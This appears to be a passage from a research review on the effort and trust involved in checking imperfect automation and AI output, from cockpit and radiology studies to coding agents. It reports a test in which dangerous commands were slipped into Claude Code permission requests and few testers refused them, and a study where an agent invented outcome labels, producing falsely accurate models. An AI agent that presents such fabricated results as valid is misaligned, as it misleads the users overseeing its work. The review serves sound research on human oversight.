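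How much a system does on its own also affects what its supervisor experiences. In *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant*, students carried out an emergency procedure in a simulated control room. Under "management by consent", the system performed steps when the operator directed it to. Under "management by exception", it ran largely by itself unless special circumstances arose. Average NASA-TLX scores did not differ significantly (22.2 and 25.4, respectively). However, participants felt more time pressure under management by exception (28.1 compared with 19.1), perhaps because the system no longer waited for them. They also responded about a fifth faster to a secondary task, which suggests that they had more spare capacity. The Tesla drivers showed the reverse pattern, with experienced users feeling less loaded but having less spare capacity.

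The control-room researchers also measured trust, brain activity and heart signals. Participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about trust and interaction with automation tended to trust this system more, with correlations of 0.37 and 0.43 under the two arrangements. These correlations don't show whether trust changed workload. The researchers also compared their results with an earlier experiment without automation, in which the average NASA-TLX score was 30.9. But participants in that experiment worked in crews of three and did the steps in a different order, so automation may not explain the whole difference.

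The US Army experiment by Ranes and colleagues did vary reliability. Its 17 aviators managed four simulated flight tasks at once and could hand any of them to automation, which was 70% reliable in two five-minute trials and 90% reliable in two others. A 10% increase in the use of automation went with a rise of 1.06 points in task score, but no detectable change in workload ratings during the trials. As in the quality-control experiments, the aviators may have put the capacity they gained into their other tasks. They may also have used automation most when they were busiest, which would hide any reduction in workload. They were indeed more likely to accept the system's prompts to switch it on when their workload was high.

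Neither reliability nor reported trust predicted how much the aviators used the automation. The workload analysis compared ratings with how long the automation was on, so it does not show whether the 70% version was more tiring than the 90% version. Five minutes may also be too short for people to notice the difference and change how they work.

### How false alarms and misses load the user

Two aids with the same reliability can place very different demands on their users. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, had 39 student pilots fly a simulated drone. The pilots flew to targets and reported on them, searched a camera image for small camouflaged objects, and watched gauges for system failures. One group had no alerts for these failures, another had perfect alerts, and the other two had alerts that were 60%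 reliable. One of the 60% reliable systems gave three false alarms and missed one of the ten failures, while the other gave one false alarm and missed three failures.

| Measure | No alerts | Perfect alerts | Alerts prone to false alarms | Alerts prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent looking at the gauges | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Camouflaged objects found in calm periods | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |
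| Failures detected in busy periods | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Time to respond to a failure in busy periods | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Time until the first look at the gauges in busy periods | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |

Pilots whose alerts were prone to miss failures could not assume that silence meant nothing was wrong. They spent more time looking at the gauges than pilots who had no alerts, but detected no more failures. They also tended to find fewer objects in the camera image. When an alert did sound, they looked at the gauges within about four seconds, as quickly as the group with perfect alerts.

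False alarms mainly affected what pilots did after an alert. Pilots took 16 seconds on average to look at the gauges, and then about seven more to respond. Wickens and colleagues think pilots spent the additional time making sure the alert was true. If they are right, the delay roughly measures how long checking takes, which researchers usually have to infer. The false alarms also seem to have made pilots generally suspicious of the system. Although it missed few failures, they looked at the gauges about as much as pilots without alerts did.

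Misses make users watch the raw data continuously, while false alarms interrupt them and make each alert harder to act on. The drone experiment recorded pilots' performance and eye movements but not the workload they felt. With only about ten pilots in each group, several differences were only marginally significant, including those in the number of camouflaged objects found.

Whether false alarms or misses do more harm depends on the task. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe tested collision alerts in two experiments, each with 12 student pilots who kept a cursor on target while watching for approaching aircraft. The alerts were about 75% reliable in both. In one experiment false alarms and misses were equally common, and in the other there were four false alarms for every miss. Tracking errors were about 11%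 smaller with the system that gave more false alarms, presumably because pilots needed to watch the traffic less when it gave no alert. Pilots using this system responded about a second more slowly under some conditions, but they were much better at telling real conflicts from harmless traffic. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain this improvement, which was far larger than the slight difference in accuracy between the two systems.

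They recommend accepting some extra false alarms to avoid misses, but only within limits. About 70% of the alerts in their second experiment were true. When dangerous events are rare, well over half of all alerts may be false, as with the program that circles nodules, and users may then start to ignore the alerts.

### The 70% crossover

A widely cited estimate is that an aid must be more than about 70% reliable to improve performance. It comes from *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, a 2007 synthesis by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon that combined 35 data points from 20 studies. Each point compared people's performance with an imperfect aid to their performance without one. The benefit shrank roughly linearly as reliability fell, and disappeared at about 70%. Below that, people generally did worse with the aid than without it.

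This crossover describes performance, so it doesn't show whether an aid makes work easier or more tiring. People could in principle have matched their unaided performance by ignoring a poor aid, so the losses suggest that they kept using it or that it distracted them. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, which puts the threshold at 70–75%, observes that people often rely on flawed automation to save mental resources for other tasks. Someone who does this may perform worse with a 65% reliable aid but find the work easier, while someone else may perform better with an 80% reliable aid because she works hard to catch its errors.

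Even for performance, 70% is an average over quite different situations. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) object in *Effects of System Reliability on Workload and Performance in Image Recognition Tasks* that the synthesis did not define reliability precisely in terms of misses and false alarms, and that it mixed tasks from aviation, driving and the military. A single threshold can also be misleading when the target is rare. If 5% of scans show a nodule, a program that never circles anything is 95% reliable but finds no nodules.

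### Searching for a peak at partial trust

Comparisons between two levels of trust mostly suggest that workload is higher when trust is lower. In *Effects of automation trust in drivers' visual distraction during automation*, drivers with low trust in automation rated their cognitive load (5.58 vs. 3.83) and effort (5.63 vs. 3.96) higher than drivers with high trust did. Ranes and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Park and colleagues in which people reported more workload as their trust in an unreliable system fell. These results fit a steady rise in workload as trust falls, but they also fit a peak at partial trust if the low-trust groups were still near the middle of the range. Drivers who trusted the automation so little that they ignored it might have reported less workload than those groups.

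Lower trust in an aid does not always clearly increase workload. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, an experiment with about 190 participants, people given less reliable advice trusted it less (2.30 compared with 3.14) and took longer to reach correct decisions (17.2 seconds compared with 14.3), but their workload ratings did not differ significantly. The display design did affect workload ratings, which averaged 53.0 for a highly transparent version and 57.6 for a moderately transparent one.

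Transparency had the opposite effect in another US Army experiment. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested 24 aviators and found that displays of the automation's state and reasoning increased their workload. The aviators already had several displays to watch, so the explanations may have taken more attention than they saved. Researchers who compare aids of different reliability need to keep the display constant, or they may mistake the effort of reading it for an effect of trust.

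*When automation fails*, by Stasch and Mack, comes closer to testing the peak. Its 48 participants performed four cockpit-like tasks at once. One of these, a tracking task, was fully manual, fully automated, or automated by a system that failed half the time. Average trust was 5.35 for the reliable system and 3.28 for the unreliable one. Mental workload averaged 10.96 with the reliable system and 11.86 with both the unreliable system and fully manual tracking.

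The unreliable system did about half of the tracking but did not reduce participants' workload. Eye tracking showed that they looked at the tracking task about 465 times with the unreliable system, compared with 476 times under manual control and 234 times with the reliable system. Apparently they had to keep watching in case they needed to take over, and this effort offset the effort saved on tracking. However, workload under partial trust did not rise above the manual level, so it did not form a high peak.

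Only the experiment by Xu and colleagues measured workload both without an aid and at three levels of aid reliability. Its 36 students pressed one key for images of passenger vehicles and another for images of other vehicles. In the aided conditions, a system had supposedly selected the images and labelled every one as a passenger vehicle. The labels were right in about 50%, 70% or 90% of cases, and the researchers told participants which figure applied. Participants could accept the label at once or judge the image for themselves.

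| Measure | No aid | 50% reliable | 70% reliable | 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall NASA-TLX score | 33.9 | 35.3 | 31.2 | 25.2 |
| Mental demand | 41.8 | 46.4 | 40.3 | 29.6 |
| Effort | 43.8 | 42.9 | 35.9 | 24.9 |
| Time for 30 images | 32.8 s | 33.0 s | 31.3 s | 27.1 s |
| Correct answers | 95.9% | 95.7% | 95.4% | 96.6% |

The overall workload score fell at each step as reliability rose from 50% to 90%. If workload peaked at partial trust, it should have been highest with the 70% reliable system. With two possible answers, a label that is right half of the time carries no information, so participants had every reason to ignore the 50% reliable system. A straight line fitted to the results suggested that the aid neither added to workload nor reduced it at about 57% reliability. That is lower than the 70% crossover for performance, but reliability explained only 11% of the variation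 in workload, so the 57% figure is only a rough estimate.

Workload was slightly higher with the useless 50% system than with no aid, though the difference was too small to rule out chance. Xu and colleagues suggest that people could not entirely ignore the labels. This is hard to judge because every participant did the unaided task first. If practice made the later conditions feel easier, it may have hidden part of the extra workload from the 50% system. The order of the three aided conditions varied between participants, so comparisons among them are more reliable.

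These results look most like the radiologist's effort curve for compulsory checking. Participants evidently checked the labels even though they didn't have to. Accepting every label from the 90% reliable system would have made them right about 90% of the time, but they were right 96.6% of the time, so they must have caught at least about two thirds of its errors. A good aid seems to have made checking quicker and easier without making people stop.

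However, the task was poorly suited to detecting hesitation. Participants spent about a second on each image, so deliberating about whether to look could hardly have saved them effort. They also knew how reliable the system was and could settle on one approach for all 30 images. Hesitation is more likely when a check takes several minutes and the user has to guess how far to trust each output. Averaging may also flatten a peak if it comes at a different reliability for each person. If one user wavers over a 60% reliable aid and another over an 85% reliable one, the group average would show only a slight rise.

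A later experiment measured trust, but not workload, at three levels of reliability. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) had 18 graduate students search X-ray images of baggage for weapons and other forbidden items, using a system that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. In interviews, participants with the 70% system said they felt compelled to check every image it marked as safe, while those with the 90% system were willing to follow its advice. Response times did not differ significantly, but each level had only six participants. The interviews are consistent with a steady increase in checking as reliability falls, but they do not show that workload rose.

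None of these experiments measured workload at three or more levels of trust. The evidence on reliability suggests that workload rises as aids get worse, up to roughly the level of unaided work, rather than peaking in the middle. It may rise further, since the drone pilots whose alerts were prone to misses watched their gauges more than pilots without alerts did. A better test would measure each person's trust and workload repeatedly, using outputs that take significant time to check and letting people abandon the aid. Experimenters would also need to time the decision to check separately from the check itself, because in the model only hesitation over whether to check produces a peak.

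## The effort of checking AI output at work

In the laboratory experiments, a check usually took seconds and the experimenters knew the right answer. At work, a person may need an hour to find out whether a language model's code or analysis is good enough to use, and may never learn whether the check was thorough. Researchers have timed a few groups of people doing such work, a software company has logged what its users approve, and several organisations have asked workers to estimate their own time and strain. The timings and logs come almost entirely from programming, so they may not apply to other office work.

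### Timing software developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial by METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a random draw determined whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

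Developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still thought it had cut it by 20%. They reported their own time for each task, but most also recorded their screens for the researchers.

Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Three quarters said they read every line of AI code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. In 44 recorded tasks, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, and reviewing and cleaning up took about 11 of those minutes, equal to more than half of the extra time. But developers also spent time writing prompts and waiting for answers, and they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, so the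 slowdown has no single cause. The 9% probably leaves out some checking, because the researchers counted testing and debugging separately, and running AI code is one way to check it.

In the cost model, people who can choose freely lose time only if they hesitate or misjudge the program, and these developers misjudged it on average. Some said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have accepted slower work because it was easier. The trial measured time but not workload, so its results can't confirm this explanation or rule it out.

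Developers now use much better tools, so the 19% figure is out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, although both confidence intervals include zero (-38% to +9% and -15% to +9%). METR considers even these results unreliable and thinks the true savings are probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, at least not for the new rate of $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and AI would probably have helped most with those.

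The second trial also showed that this kind of work has become hard to time. Many developers now use agents, AI systems that carry out a long series of steps on their own. They often switched to another task while an agent worked, and then struggled to say how long the first task had taken them.

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) avoids this problem by estimating time savings from records of agent sessions. For seven METR staff in January 2026, it estimates a savings factor of about 1.5 to 13 on the tasks they did with an agent, which METR treats as a soft upper bound on the real gain. None of METR's later results shows how much time people spent checking, so the 9% from early 2025 remains the most direct measurement, although developers have since replaced the tools used in that study.

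### What users of coding agents approve

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Survey respondents used the company's Claude models in 59% of their work on average, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of it. That range includes both people who delegate nothing and people who delegate a fifth of their work. Respondents may also have disagreed about whether light supervision counts as full delegation. The questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, has the same lowest range for expected delegation a year ahead, so it could not separately identify people who expected to delegate nothing.

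The engineers' reasons for delegating resemble the cost model. They preferred to hand over tasks when errors would do little harm or the result was easy to check. One praised Claude for everything where "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". Respondents generally reported saving some time, but a number of them spent much longer on tasks with Claude because they had to understand its code and clean it up. Understanding it took extra mental effort because they hadn't written it.

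Anthropic also analysed 200,000 Claude Code sessions by its staff from February and August 2025. Between those months, the average longest run of actions without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2, and the average number of human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Staff intervened less often, though they were also giving the agent harder tasks. The logs do not record how carefully staff read the results. The survey has a different weakness, because its respondents were not anonymous and were assessing their employer's product.

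Permission requests provide more direct evidence. In its original default mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests, up from 93% in earlier company figures covered in *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, its engineers use the term "approval fatigue" to describe how people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve.

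A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. If 97% of commands are harmless, someone who examines every one carefully will also approve 97%. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. A bad plan can waste an hour, whereas most single commands matter little, so it makes sense to read plans more carefully. Anthropic estimates that approval requests require dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. If each took ten seconds to examine, 200 of them would take 33 minutes.

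Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to find out whether people notice dangerous commands. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and at some point in each session a clearly dangerous command replaced the one in a permission request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, so most of them were recognisable as dangerous. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They may have grown tired, or they may have reasonably inferred from dozens of harmless requests that the next one would be harmless too.

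The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, so real users might have been more careful. Anthropic also published the experiment to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with the automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. But many real users had already stopped reviewing individual commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and about half of the command-line version's active users had written rules that let certain commands run without a request.

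Experienced users check individual actions less. New users approve all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on another Anthropic study. Resilient Cyber puts the figure for experienced users at over 40%. Experienced users may have learned where the agent is reliable, like the radiologist who knows that her program does well in the open lung. They may also have become used to pressing "approve". Researchers cannot use the logs to distinguish between these explanations.

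### Surveys of time and fatigue

Outside software companies, people have mostly estimated the effort of checking AI output themselves. Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026) announced a survey of 6,000 full-time digital workers in the United States, Britain and Australia. Glean sells workplace AI systems, and its own research institute published the survey with university researchers. *Botsitting* (rawveg, 2026) reports that respondents also spent 6.4 hours a week giving AI systems context, supervising them, and correcting and cleaning up their output, which the institute calls "botsitting".

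The 6.4 hours include time spent giving the system information before it produces anything, as well as time spent checking. Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* argues that more than half of the 11 hours saved is spent on other work, which would leave 4.6 hours. But it is unclear whether to subtract the 6.4 hours, because some respondents may already have allowed for the extra work when they estimated their savings.

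METR's research is a reason to doubt such estimates in general. In its 2025 trial, developers misjudged AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points, even though they had just done the tasks. METR (2026) later surveyed 349 technical workers, who gave a median estimate that AI tripled their speed but estimated that it raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier error, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. If people misjudge the total time a task takes, they are unlikely to know how many minutes they spent checking.

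Reports of tiredness are harder to dismiss, because a person's own account is reasonable evidence of how tired they feel. Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026), in *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies for Boston Consulting Group. They define "AI brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of the workers who used AI said they had experienced it. According to ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*, the figure was 26% in marketing, 18% in software development and about 9% among managers and leaders.

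Particle's *Harvard Study Finds 'AI Brain Fry' Affecting 14% of Heavy AI Users* describes a survey in which workers whose jobs involved a lot of AI oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. However, companies may give the most AI tools to people who already have too much to do, in which case the heavy workload would have come before the AI. Answering "yes" to the survey's question about brain fry also meant attributing fatigue to AI, though people could hardly know how tired the same job would have made them without it.

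The closest evidence on partial trust is a 2025 survey of 319 knowledge workers by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University. Workers who were more confident in the AI on a given task reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own abilities reported more. This fits the cost model, but the same workers reported both their confidence and, from memory, how much they had thought about past tasks. Someone who found a task easy might have concluded that the AI was good, so the survey can't show that confidence reduced thinking. Microsoft, like Glean and Anthropic, sells AI products.

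People may have to check AI output more when the AI works badly for them. The survey of Kenyan and Nigerian users by Oyemike and colleagues at the design company YUX Design covered four kinds of problem. About 52% of respondents had met cultural or language problems, such as misunderstood dialects, and 43% had trouble with slow connections, expensive data or old devices. About 34% had received unreliable or locally irrelevant answers, and 14% had struggled to phrase or organise requests as the system expected. People with more kinds of problem consulted more sources when they checked an answer, but the correlation was very weak (0.147). Checking was associated with unreliable answers, but had little or no association with connection or phrasing problems.

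Checking an answer means opening other websites to compare sources, which takes longer on a slow connection and costs more where data is expensive. A user in Lagos may therefore have to pay more than a user in London to check an answer, and may also have more reason to check it. The survey counted sources but did not measure time, money or mental effort, so it does not show how large this burden is.

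### Trust, expertise and mental effort

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon, measured participants' trust and then observed them working, instead of asking them to recall their work. The participants were 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at a large technology company. Each had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, using an AI coding agent and thinking aloud. Afterwards they did two related tasks without AI and rated their mental demand, effort, frustration and time pressure.

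Participants who had been more willing to trust the agent and delegate to it were more confident in the result (a correlation of 0.68) and more satisfied with using AI (0.53), but their work was no more complete or valid. They also tended to report lower cognitive load, but this correlation (-0.39) was not statistically significant (p = .087). With 20 people, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about -0.7 to slightly above zero. This result is too uncertain to support the statement in Ma and colleagues' introduction that trusting participants experienced lower cognitive load.

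Even a firm correlation would have been hard to interpret. Participants with more trust also tended to have more expertise in data science (a correlation of 0.51), and that expertise might have made the task less taxing for them. The ratings may also partly reflect the half hour of work without AI. Still, one participant illustrates how low trust can make work harder. A designer with little expertise and the lowest trust score felt uncomfortable asking the agent to do things she did not understand, but had no alternative. She rated her cognitive load at 4 out of 5 and her confidence at 1. Under the cost model, she would either check the output or do the work herself, but she could do neither.

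Expertise helped people check the agent's work, but checking still took time. Experts were more likely than novices to divide the problem into steps, explore the data themselves and question what the agent produced. On average, they answered 51% of the questions about their own model, compared with 22% for novices. The seven participants who understood their work best completed about 30% of the task, while the others completed 76%. Half an hour was evidently too short to both produce the analysis and understand it. Some experts chose to delegate nearly everything, and three of the eight scored zero on understanding.

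Before the observed session, participants also rated how involved they usually were when they worked with AI, and the researchers later rated how involved they had been during the session. Novices rated themselves about one point higher than the researchers did on a five-point scale, while experts' ratings were about the same as the researchers' on average. The task was unfamiliar, so novices may supervise AI more closely in their normal jobs. If they don't, the workers who know least about a subject will exaggerate their checking the most in questionnaires.

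### Length, visibility and the number of agents

AI makes it easy to produce long output, which takes more time to read. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of expected work when they could use AI. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, cites a much larger increase at Anthropic, which reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output there, though others at METR disagree, and the calculation assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before. A person who used to spend half an hour a day reading new code would need four hours to read eight times as much at the same speed. One expert in the study by Ma and colleagues said, "I don't verify thousands of lines of code."

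Length matters less if errors are easy to see. In the two tasks without AI, participants looked for mistakes in a plan and an analysis that the researchers had prepared. More than half of them noticed most of the mistakes apparent from the text. For instance, 70% objected that the analysis left out people who did not use the software it was about. Almost nobody found mistakes that required comparing a statement with the numbers behind it. The analysis reported correlations of around -0.005, practically no relationship, and then explained what a negative relationship would mean. None of the 20 participants pointed this out.

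The main task contained an error that was even harder to see. The data did not record who had left the company, so the agent tended to make this information up from the same measurements it then used to make predictions. The resulting model looked extremely accurate because it was predicting its own inputs. This happened in 11 of the 15 analyses that included a model, and none of the 11 participants noticed, although four were experts. To find the error, they would have had to distrust a good result and trace how the agent produced it. Several participants asked the agent to check its own work, which took almost no effort, but the two who completed the whole task this way still missed the error.

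Supervising several agents at once adds the effort of switching between them. METR found signs that staff who ran more agents at the same time saved more time, but there is a limit to how many one person can supervise properly. If an agent works for 20 minutes and its output takes 5 minutes to check, each cycle of work and checking lasts 25 minutes, so one person can keep five agents busy. If checking takes 10 minutes, the cycle lasts 30 minutes and the limit is three. With more agents, finished work piles up unless the person checks less carefully. Switching also takes time, so the practical limit is lower.

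The Boston Consulting Group survey found a similar limit for tools. According to Particle, workers felt more productive as they went from one AI tool to three, and less productive with more than three. Two participants in the study by Ma and colleagues divided their work among several agents, which took longer than they had expected. One of them, an experienced data scientist, ran out of time before he could review any of the agents' output.

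## What counts as automation bias

The data scientist who ran out of time to review his agents' output relied on unchecked work, but that alone does not show automation bias. Whether it was automation bias also depends on what evidence he could have consulted and why he didn't.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, use the term broadly for a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, which covers almost anyone who follows a wrong output. In a 1998 study of pilots, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues defined it more narrowly as the errors people make when they use automated cues as a mental shortcut, or "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

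They divided these errors into two kinds. A person makes an omission error by missing a problem because the aid did not report it, and a commission error by acting on a wrong output despite available evidence against it. The radiologist makes an omission error if she moves on from an unmarked scan with a visible nodule, and a commission error if she orders further tests because the program circled what is plainly a blood vessel. In both cases she could have seen from the scan that the program was wrong. If the nodule is too faint for anyone to see, she has still followed a wrong output, but her mistake is not automation bias because she had no evidence to neglect.

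### The 1999 flight experiment

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people with and without an aid on a simulated flight task. Eighty students each used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. Whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge entered its red zone, the student had to press the correct button. There were 100 such events over eight trials of about eight minutes each.

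Half of the students also had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The researchers warned these students that the aid was imperfect and told them the gauges and map were always right. Afterwards, everyone in the aided group remembered that the gauges and map were accurate, but 3 of the 40 also said the aid was completely reliable.

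The table shows the average number of correct responses. Most of the figures follow from results that Skitka reports in *Automation*, a longer account written for NASA. The figure of 6.0 is the unaided group's total minus the figures for the other events.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
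| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to announce, while unaided students missed 3% of the same events. The aided students also followed about 65% of the aid's six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six, and only one followed none.

In their abstract, Skitka and colleagues wrote that participants without the aid outperformed those who had it, which is true of the 12 events on which the aid failed but not of the task as a whole. Participants with the aid gained about 11 correct responses on the other 88 events and lost about 6 on the 12 failures. If the gain and loss per event stayed the same, the aid would do more harm than good below roughly 80% reliability. This estimate is rough, partly because people would probably follow a less reliable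 aid less often. The scoring also varied, since any response to an unannounced event, even a wrong one, counted as noticing it.

The aided students underestimated the aid. On average they believed that it announced 81% of events and that 82% of its instructions were right, when both figures were actually 94%. They trusted it only partly, yet still followed most of its wrong instructions. The aid also did not seem to make their work easier. Both groups rated the task as equally difficult and reported equal effort, and the aided students were no better at following the target.

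Students who thought the aid gave wrong instructions more often made fewer omission and commission errors (correlations of -0.35 and -0.44). Skitka describes this result backwards, as if students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, apparently because of a mistake about the sign. The correlations do not show that distrust prevented errors, because students who caught a wrong instruction learned from it that the aid could be wrong.

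The commission errors have another possible explanation. The aid always recommended doing something, while the gauges often implied doing nothing, so some students may have preferred to act. Skitka tested this with 200 other students, who read about a conflict between a computer and gauges in an aircraft, a car or a nuclear power plant, and were told how reliable each source was. They showed no overall preference for the computer. In the car and power plant scenarios, where only one source called for action, they tended to side with that source.

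Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to check, not because they check and discount what they find. However, the students in these scenarios were told about the conflict explicitly and had no other tasks. Someone who has to discover a conflict while flying may treat it differently.

### Complacency and attention

Complacency concerns how someone monitors a system, whereas automation bias appears in decisions on particular cases. Suppose a radiologist uses a program that marks nodules on scans. If she looks at unmarked scans too briefly, given how often the program misses nodules, she is complacent even in a month when it misses none. If she overlooks a visible nodule for this reason, she has also made an omission error.

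Because complacency and automation bias overlap so much, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed a joint explanation in their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They argued that complacency and most automation bias arise when people withdraw attention from the raw data. How much attention they withdraw depends on the person, the situation and the system together. This withdrawal can reinforce itself, as in the simulation by Biswas, because skipped checks seldom have visible consequences. Noticing a failure leads people to attend to the raw data more.

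This account leaves open whether users fail to look at the data or look without taking it in. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) investigated this in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* with 56 engineering students, who supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Forty-two had an aid that diagnosed faults and were warned to check its diagnoses, while the other 14 had no aid. To check a diagnosis, students had to click on a tank, flow meter or graph, which then showed its reading for ten seconds, so the researchers knew which data each student had opened.

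After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students accepted it. Of the 14 students without the aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly. Of the 18 who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened all the readings needed to recognize the error. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it spent no longer than they had when the aid was right.

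In a second experiment, with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the student had seen. Eleven had accepted it:

- Six had not opened all the necessary readings.
- Four had opened them all but could not report them correctly. Three of these said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when it was actually much too low.
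- One knew that the readings contradicted the aid but could not clearly explain why he had followed it.

Manzey and colleagues call the middle group's error "looking but not seeing" and compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people look at something without noticing it. The students may instead have noticed the reading but interpreted it as the diagnosis led them to expect, or their memory of it may have changed after they decided. Four people are too few to show which explanation is right. Whatever the cause, the aid's output seems to have made the checks worse, since nearly everyone without the aid in the first experiment diagnosed the fault correctly.

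The second experiment also suggests that trust can recover without a matching drop in checking. The aid gave some students a wrong diagnosis at the start, and their trust fell sharply. Their trust slowly recovered over about 20 correct diagnoses, but they continued to open 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for students who had not seen the aid fail.

### Anchoring and justified deference

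Anchoring is the tendency of a judgement to shift towards an earlier suggestion, whether a person or a program made it. Suppose the program measures a nodule at 9 millimetres and the radiologist, who would have measured 6 on her own, writes down 8. A colleague's note might have had the same effect. Anchoring can therefore produce the errors that researchers count as automation bias even when automation plays no special part. One way to test for anchoring is to have her record her own measurement before she sees the program's, which should weaken the effect.

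It is also possible to follow a wrong output for good reasons. Suppose that on a yes-or-no question the program is right 90% of the time and the radiologist, working alone, 80% of the time, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the program is right is

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 69%

She should therefore follow the program when they disagree, unless she knows something particular about the case. She will sometimes be wrong, but she would be wrong more often if she overruled it. But if she were right 95% of the time on her own, the program would be right in only 32% of their disagreements, and she should normally trust herself.

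This matters more as AI systems improve. A 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA, which Medical Economics covered, cites data suggesting that where AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, it also outperforms people working with AI. A doctor who defers to such a system may be helping her patients. But a system that performs well on average can still do badly in some cases, and a radiologist who knows that her program does badly near the heart has good reason to overrule it there.

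### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish two forms of automation bias by how the user treats contrary evidence. In weak automation bias, the user follows the aid without consulting accessible evidence that contradicts it. In strong automation bias, the user attends to that evidence and follows the aid anyway. They count evidence as accessible if someone with the expertise for the job could recognise the contradiction with enough thought, unless consulting it would be unreasonably burdensome.

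Jovchevski and colleagues assign different kinds of fault to weak and strong automation bias. Weak automation bias resembles negligence, because a user whose mistakes could harm others should have checked. In strong automation bias, the user did check but treated the aid as a higher authority than her own judgement. They argue that she thereby fails in her duty to exercise judgement and compromises her autonomy. They don't count errors caused by an unreasonable workload as automation bias, which suggests that whoever set the workload is to blame.

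Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis in the second life-support experiment, six fit the weak form and one fit the strong form. The other four fit neither form well. They had opened the evidence but had not noticed that it conflicted with the aid's diagnosis, so they could hardly have deferred to the aid over that conflict. An auditor who read the logs would find a complete check and no obvious negligence. If many errors at work are like this, records of what people opened will not be a reliable way to assign blame.

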